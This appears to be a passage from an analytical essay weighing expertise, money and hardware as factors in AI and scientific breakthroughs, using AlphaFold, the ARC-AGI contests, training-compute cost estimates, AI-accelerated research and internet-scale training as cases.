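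The final step in the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, had no blueprint. Wiles presented his argument in June 1993, and about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on it for about a year, first alone and then with Taylor, and almost gave up before he realised that an approach he had discarded earlier would repair the proof. Nobody could have divided that work among dozens of agents without first knowing what was missing. Anthropic's agents began in August 2026, 31 years after the repair was published.

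## How much expertise, money and hardware decide

Agents could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem because they knew what each step had to prove. A company's advantages may help less when nobody knows the method yet. Money pays for salaries, data and chips, but a good research team can take years to build, and chips help only once somebody has an idea worth testing on them.

In one public contest, DeepMind entered as a newcomer and beat academic groups that had worked on the problem for decades. In another, small teams each used about ten dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI soon passed their scores by spending far more.

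### Academic groups and AlphaFold

A protein is a long chain of small units called residues, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. At CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict protein shapes that other laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

By 2018 academic groups had found that they could guess which residues touch in a folded protein by comparing versions of the protein from thousands of species. If two residues touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two tend to change together as the protein evolves. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago had made these guesses much more accurate with a deep neural network, and had published the method.

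DeepMind first entered that year, at CASP13, with a system called AlphaFold. In *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe how a neural network predicted the distances between pairs of residues, which give more information than whether the residues touch. One version of AlphaFold turned these distances into a score for any possible shape, then repeatedly adjusted a shape to improve its score. This worked about as well as older search methods that needed more computing. Xu's group was also starting to predict distances, so the central idea wasn't DeepMind's alone.

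CASP's main measure, GDT_TS, rates how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, from 0 to 100. According to *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), the best result rose from about 40 at the previous contest to about 58, which was 1.8 times the usual improvement, while the second-placed team improved by roughly the usual amount. The usual improvement was therefore about 10 points every two years, and at that rate the academic groups would have reached 58 about a year and a half after DeepMind did.

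Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered the contest himself, wrote the best-known analysis of the result, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, had lost to a DeepMind team of about ten whose expertise was mostly in machine learning. AlQuraishi called this an indictment of academic science and thought it showed how inefficiently that science was organised.

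The result also counts against predicting winners from the number of researchers. In Bostrom's model, 200 academics would find a missing idea before a team of ten about 95% of the time. But DeepMind's ten could all work on the same program, while the academics were spread across dozens of laboratories. Each laboratory had its own software and needed its own publications, and students left once they had their degrees.

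Large drug companies did no better than the academics. Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 “What just happened?”* (2018) quotes AlQuraishi's complaint that a complete outsider had beaten Novartis, Merck, Pfizer and other drug companies, with their hundreds of thousands of employees, on a problem that mattered far more to them than to Alphabet. He blamed their narrow focus on particular drug targets. A company's size is a poor guide to its chances if hardly anyone there is working on the problem.

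"Complete outsider" is a little too strong for DeepMind. David Jones, who had studied protein structure at University College London for decades, co-wrote its paper, as did John Jumper, who had simulated proteins for his doctorate. DeepMind had added some experts in the field to its strong machine-learning team, which was apparently easier than adding such a team to a university laboratory.

### What the academics could reproduce

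DeepMind returned to CASP in 2020 with a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2. *DeepMind and CASP14*, from the International Union of Crystallography, reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. At that level, a prediction differs from the laboratory result by about as much as the laboratory's own error.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware roughly equal to 100 to 200 graphics chips. Renting 200 modern chips for three weeks at $2.50 an hour each would cost a university about $250,000. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded that, but probably not all the versions that DeepMind tried and rejected. Hardware therefore helped DeepMind more in finding the design than in training the final version.

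At first, nobody outside DeepMind knew exactly how AlphaFold 2 worked. After the contest, protein researchers at Oxford warned on their blog, Blopig, that a full description might take more than a year to appear. A small team from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington nearly reproduced the system in about seven months, with little more to go on than what DeepMind had said at the contest. DeepMind published its paper and code in July 2021, just as the team's system, RoseTTAFold, came out.

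AlQuraishi's group later built OpenFold, an open version that others can retrain. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without releasing its code, and within about six months academics at MIT and several companies had produced comparable systems.

These academics evidently had the expertise to build something close to AlphaFold once they knew that it was possible and roughly how it worked. Likewise, if a small project shows that a design works, a company with competent specialists could probably reproduce it, perhaps in a few months, even without the code.

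### Specialists who leave

David Silver, another of AlphaFold's authors, is one of the senior researchers who have since left large developers for start-ups. If about ten people could beat an entire field, a company that loses its ten key researchers in one line of research may lose most of its advantage there, even if it keeps all its chips. Even a rich company replaces such people slowly, as Meta's long effort to rejoin the leading developers showed.

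But experts who leave a large company don't necessarily take their expertise to a small open project. Silver and Yann LeCun raised enormous sums for their start-ups, which volunteers with an equally good idea but no reputation could not have done. These start-ups are better evidence that small teams can compete than that open ones can, and their money soon makes them large developers compared with most open projects.

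### A contest on ten dollars of computing

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, use small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle has a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did badly for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%.

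In 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, held a contest in which each team's program had 12 hours to solve 100 private puzzles on a single older graphics card or the equivalent, with no internet access. That is about $10 of computing, or ten cents a puzzle. The best team to publish its code scored 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but gave up its claim to a prize by keeping its code private. Both teams' programs relied on training a small model further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

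On 20 December, weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI announced results for a new reasoning model, o3. It was tested on a different test, a set of 100 "semi-private" puzzles that ARC Prize uses for commercial models that run on their owners' computers.

| | Best contest teams | o3 with less compute | o3 with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 private puzzles | 100 semi-private puzzles | 100 semi-private puzzles |
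| Score | 53.5% and 55.5% | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | Varied | 6 | 1,024 |
| Cost of the test | About $10 | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | About $0.10 | $26 | $4,560 |

The o3 costs are estimates that ARC Prize later raised. They also leave out the cost of training, which used 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 spending limit, so only the cheaper run qualified. For comparison, people solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

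Using 172 times as much compute roughly halved o3's error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If another halving took another 172-fold increase, 100 puzzles would cost $78 million. A large developer can buy a better score, but the price rises quickly, and a small team that finds a more efficient method can match a developer that spends far more.

OpenAI needed a new method too. ARC Prize thought nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4 more compute. It suspected that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning and uses another model to judge them, though OpenAI hadn't published the details. Figures OpenAI released in 2026 fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models improved little in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in those years came from reasoning and other later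 stages of training.

The small teams were stronger together than their separate scores suggest. ARC Prize combined a large number of the contest programs and scored 81% on the private puzzles. That is above o3's cheaper result and a few points below its expensive one, although the two test sets aren't identical. As in protein folding, the small groups collectively had much of what they needed, but competition kept them from combining it.

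OpenAI was following its own approach rather than completing the small teams' method, so it had almost nothing to catch up on under the timing condition. It released its preview of o1 while the contest was still running.

### Small teams with large models

ARC Prize has since introduced two harder versions of the test. Small teams have done best on them when they could use a large developer's model. In December 2025 Poetiq, a six-person start-up, took first place on ARC-AGI-2 with 54%. Its software called Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly and checked and revised the answers. Google's own Deep Think system had scored 45% at more than twice the cost per puzzle. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score at about half the cost. Poetiq then ran its software on GPT-5.2.

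GPT-6 Astra achieved its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with extra software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Writing such software takes skill but little hardware. A small team can therefore contribute the last improvement needed for a breakthrough, as long as it can rent the model and the model's developer hasn't already had the same idea.

### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Training a leading model is much more expensive than running one on a hundred puzzles. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models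 could have used more, since Kaplan says only "most".

An H100 chip's full speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but real training runs are slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a project reaches 40% of full speed and rents each chip for $2.50 an hour. One chip-hour then provides

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $174 million. To finish in 90 days, the project would need about 32,000 chips. The cost rises to $370 million if the chips run at 30% of full speed and each chip-hour costs $4, and falls to $111 million at 50% and $2.

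DeepSeek's R1 provides a check on this arithmetic. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations works out to 2.8 million chip-hours, the same figure DeepSeek reported for training the model R1 is built on.

| Budget | Chip-hours | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 40,000 | 5.8 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| $1 million | 400,000 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| $25 million | 10 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 14% |
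| $1 billion | 400 million | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 576% |

A volunteer project with $100,000 would need about 1,700 times as much money to pay for the run. Goertzel's $25 million would cover a seventh of it if he spent nothing on staff. A start-up with a billion dollars could pay for five such runs. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI needs only about 2 × 10²² operations, a training run would cost about $35,000, which almost anyone could afford.

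Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $109 million a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs less than two days' spending. Most of the rest pays for serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

So the cost of a single training run doesn't explain why only a few companies lead. A well-funded start-up could pay for one if it knew exactly what to run, but it is much harder to pay for all the experiments needed to find that out.

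### Better algorithms and the scale of experiments

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to the recent growth in capabilities than additional compute has. This might favour small projects, since a good algorithm can come from anyone. Algorithms also take less compute to use once other people have improved them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 suggests a factor of 16 to 60 a year once later training is included.

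For a project that wants to match a 10²⁶-operation model a year later, the $174 million falls to $58 million at the slowest estimated rate, $11 million at 16 times a year, and $3 million at 60. A small project might raise $3 million. But these savings are for matching what somebody else has already done, so a project that hopes to do something new can't count on them.

Some of the savings are free to everybody. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, compared with only 3.7 for better models. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which cost about $17 at the prices above, so almost anyone can do this kind of research.

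An improvement that works in a $17 experiment may not matter in a large one. Conversely, Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements have little effect in small training runs but a large effect in big ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. At the prices above, the smaller run costs $174 and the larger one $17 million.

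A small project could invent such a design, measure a gain of 10%, and reasonably conclude that it wasn't worth pursuing, and a company reading its paper might agree. But a company that tests 20 ideas at 10²⁴ operations each, for about $35 million in total, is much more likely to find out which one gets better with size. In research on large models, hardware can therefore partly substitute for expertise, because it lets researchers find out which ideas are good.

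Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, thinks progress may continue to speed up even without much larger training runs, because AI is taking over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Research by AI at Anthropic

If AI can do research, a company with many chips can add researchers without hiring anyone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of how far this had gone at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

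The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the conclusion is probably right and adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused the change. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, perhaps because it was slower to adopt the same kind of training. If so, the doubling came mostly from one good idea spreading between large companies, and is weaker evidence of what AI researchers can do.

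Faster engineering alone probably wouldn't double the pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because it also depends on other kinds of work, compute for experiments, data and larger training runs. If that relationship held at higher speeds, engineers would have to work six to ten times as fast to double the overall pace. A small project with excellent agents and few chips would be limited even more by compute, since it would soon have more experiments planned than it could run.

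Current models still need people to choose the experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them in deciding which goals to pursue. AI therefore mainly supplies the expertise needed to carry out a plan, and an open project may have already published its plan.

AI can speed up a company's research more than a small project's and still leave the company less time to notice the project. In the example from the start, the project needs 12 months and the company needs 2 months to decide and 5 to catch up and finish, so the company has to notice within 5 months. If AI doubles the speed of the company's research, the 5 months of work shrink to 2½, and the company can notice as late as month 7½. But if the project also works 1.4 times as fast because it rents a good model,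 it needs only about 8½ months, and the company has to notice within about 4. That is less than the original 5 months because the company's managers still take 2 months to decide.

This example assumes that the speed-up stays constant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A project that needed 12 months to build AGI would then be too late however good its idea was, unless it could use equally capable models for its own research.

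### Training over the internet

Volunteers could in principle combine hardware they already have instead of renting tens of thousands of chips. This is difficult with ordinary training, in which each chip processes part of the data and the chips exchange their calculated changes to the model after every step. Those exchanges would take far too long over home or office internet connections.

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each location trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the locations combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the locations communicate a five-hundredth as often. Small projects have since built on the method, so in this case a large developer's open research helped its smaller rivals.

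A training run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations. By 2026 a group of strangers had trained Covenant-72B over the internet. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

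The newer run was eight times as large, but 10²⁶ is about 210 times larger still. Renting enough chips for Covenant-72B would cost roughly $800,000 at the prices above. So far, training over the internet has let volunteers do what a modest grant could also have paid for. If such runs kept growing eightfold about every 16 months, they would reach 10²⁶ in about three and a half years, by which time the large developers would have moved on to larger runs.

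A small project doesn't always need a frontier-sized run. If its design shows a clear advantage at 10²³ operations, volunteers can now demonstrate it without a company's help. Every company would then know that the design is worth trying at full size.

### Renting the best model

A small group can rent a strong model for problems that need one but don't need new training. In early November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider, the start-up's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

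The start-up didn't have to train a model or employ the people who could. It chose the problem and built a system that used the model well. Anthropic presumably had at least as much access to the same model and could have attempted the conjecture first. There are far more promising problems than any company can try at once, which leaves room for smaller groups even when they all depend on the same few suppliers.

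The number of agents still matters. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. A small group can rent equally capable models, but usually not enough compute to run 10,000 agents at once, as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes.

An open project also needs the supplier's permission to use the best models. The supplier chooses who can use a non-public model, and can raise its price, limit its use or withdraw it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have also barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. A group working on a theorem can comply with that rule, but an open project close to a new kind of AI might have to complete its final step with an open-weight model several months behind the best ones.

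### Which factor matters most

Which factor comes first depends on what kind of work is left.

| Final step | Most important | Next | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a known proof into code that a computer can check | Hardware to run strong agents | Money | Expertise in the subject |
| Searching for an unknown proof or answer that a computer can check | Hardware to run strong agents | Expertise in choosing and directing the search | Money beyond the cost of the hardware |
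| Finding a better method in an established science | Expertise | Hardware for experiments | Money for more staff |
| Training a known design at full size | Money | Hardware | New ideas |
| Inventing a new kind of learning algorithm | Expertise | Hardware for experiments | Money for more staff |

Hardware matters most for translating a known proof into Lean, because agents can share the work and Lean can check it. The tokens for the Fermat run would have cost about $300,000 at list price, so a group with access to the same model would not have needed a large company's budget. When nobody has found a proof yet, choosing the problem and directing the agents matter more, but a developer with enough hardware can make up for much bad judgement by trying many approaches at once.

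AlphaFold is the main reason to rank expertise above hardware in an established science. DeepMind's final training run was within a university's reach, and drug companies with plenty of money never built an equivalent. The ranking is less certain for a new learning algorithm, because nobody has found one that replaces today's models. Hardware may matter most if the algorithm's advantage appears only in large runs, but it would hardly matter if Byrnes is right about how little compute the algorithm needs.

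Money matters most for training a known design because anyone with enough of it can rent the chips, though a company that already owns them can start sooner. A small open project is also easiest to overtake at this stage. It might show that its design works in a run of 10²² operations, which costs about $17,000, and still need 10,000 times as much compute, or about $174 million, to make the model useful. Its members' expertise is the scarce resource until they publish the result, after which the scarce resource is money.
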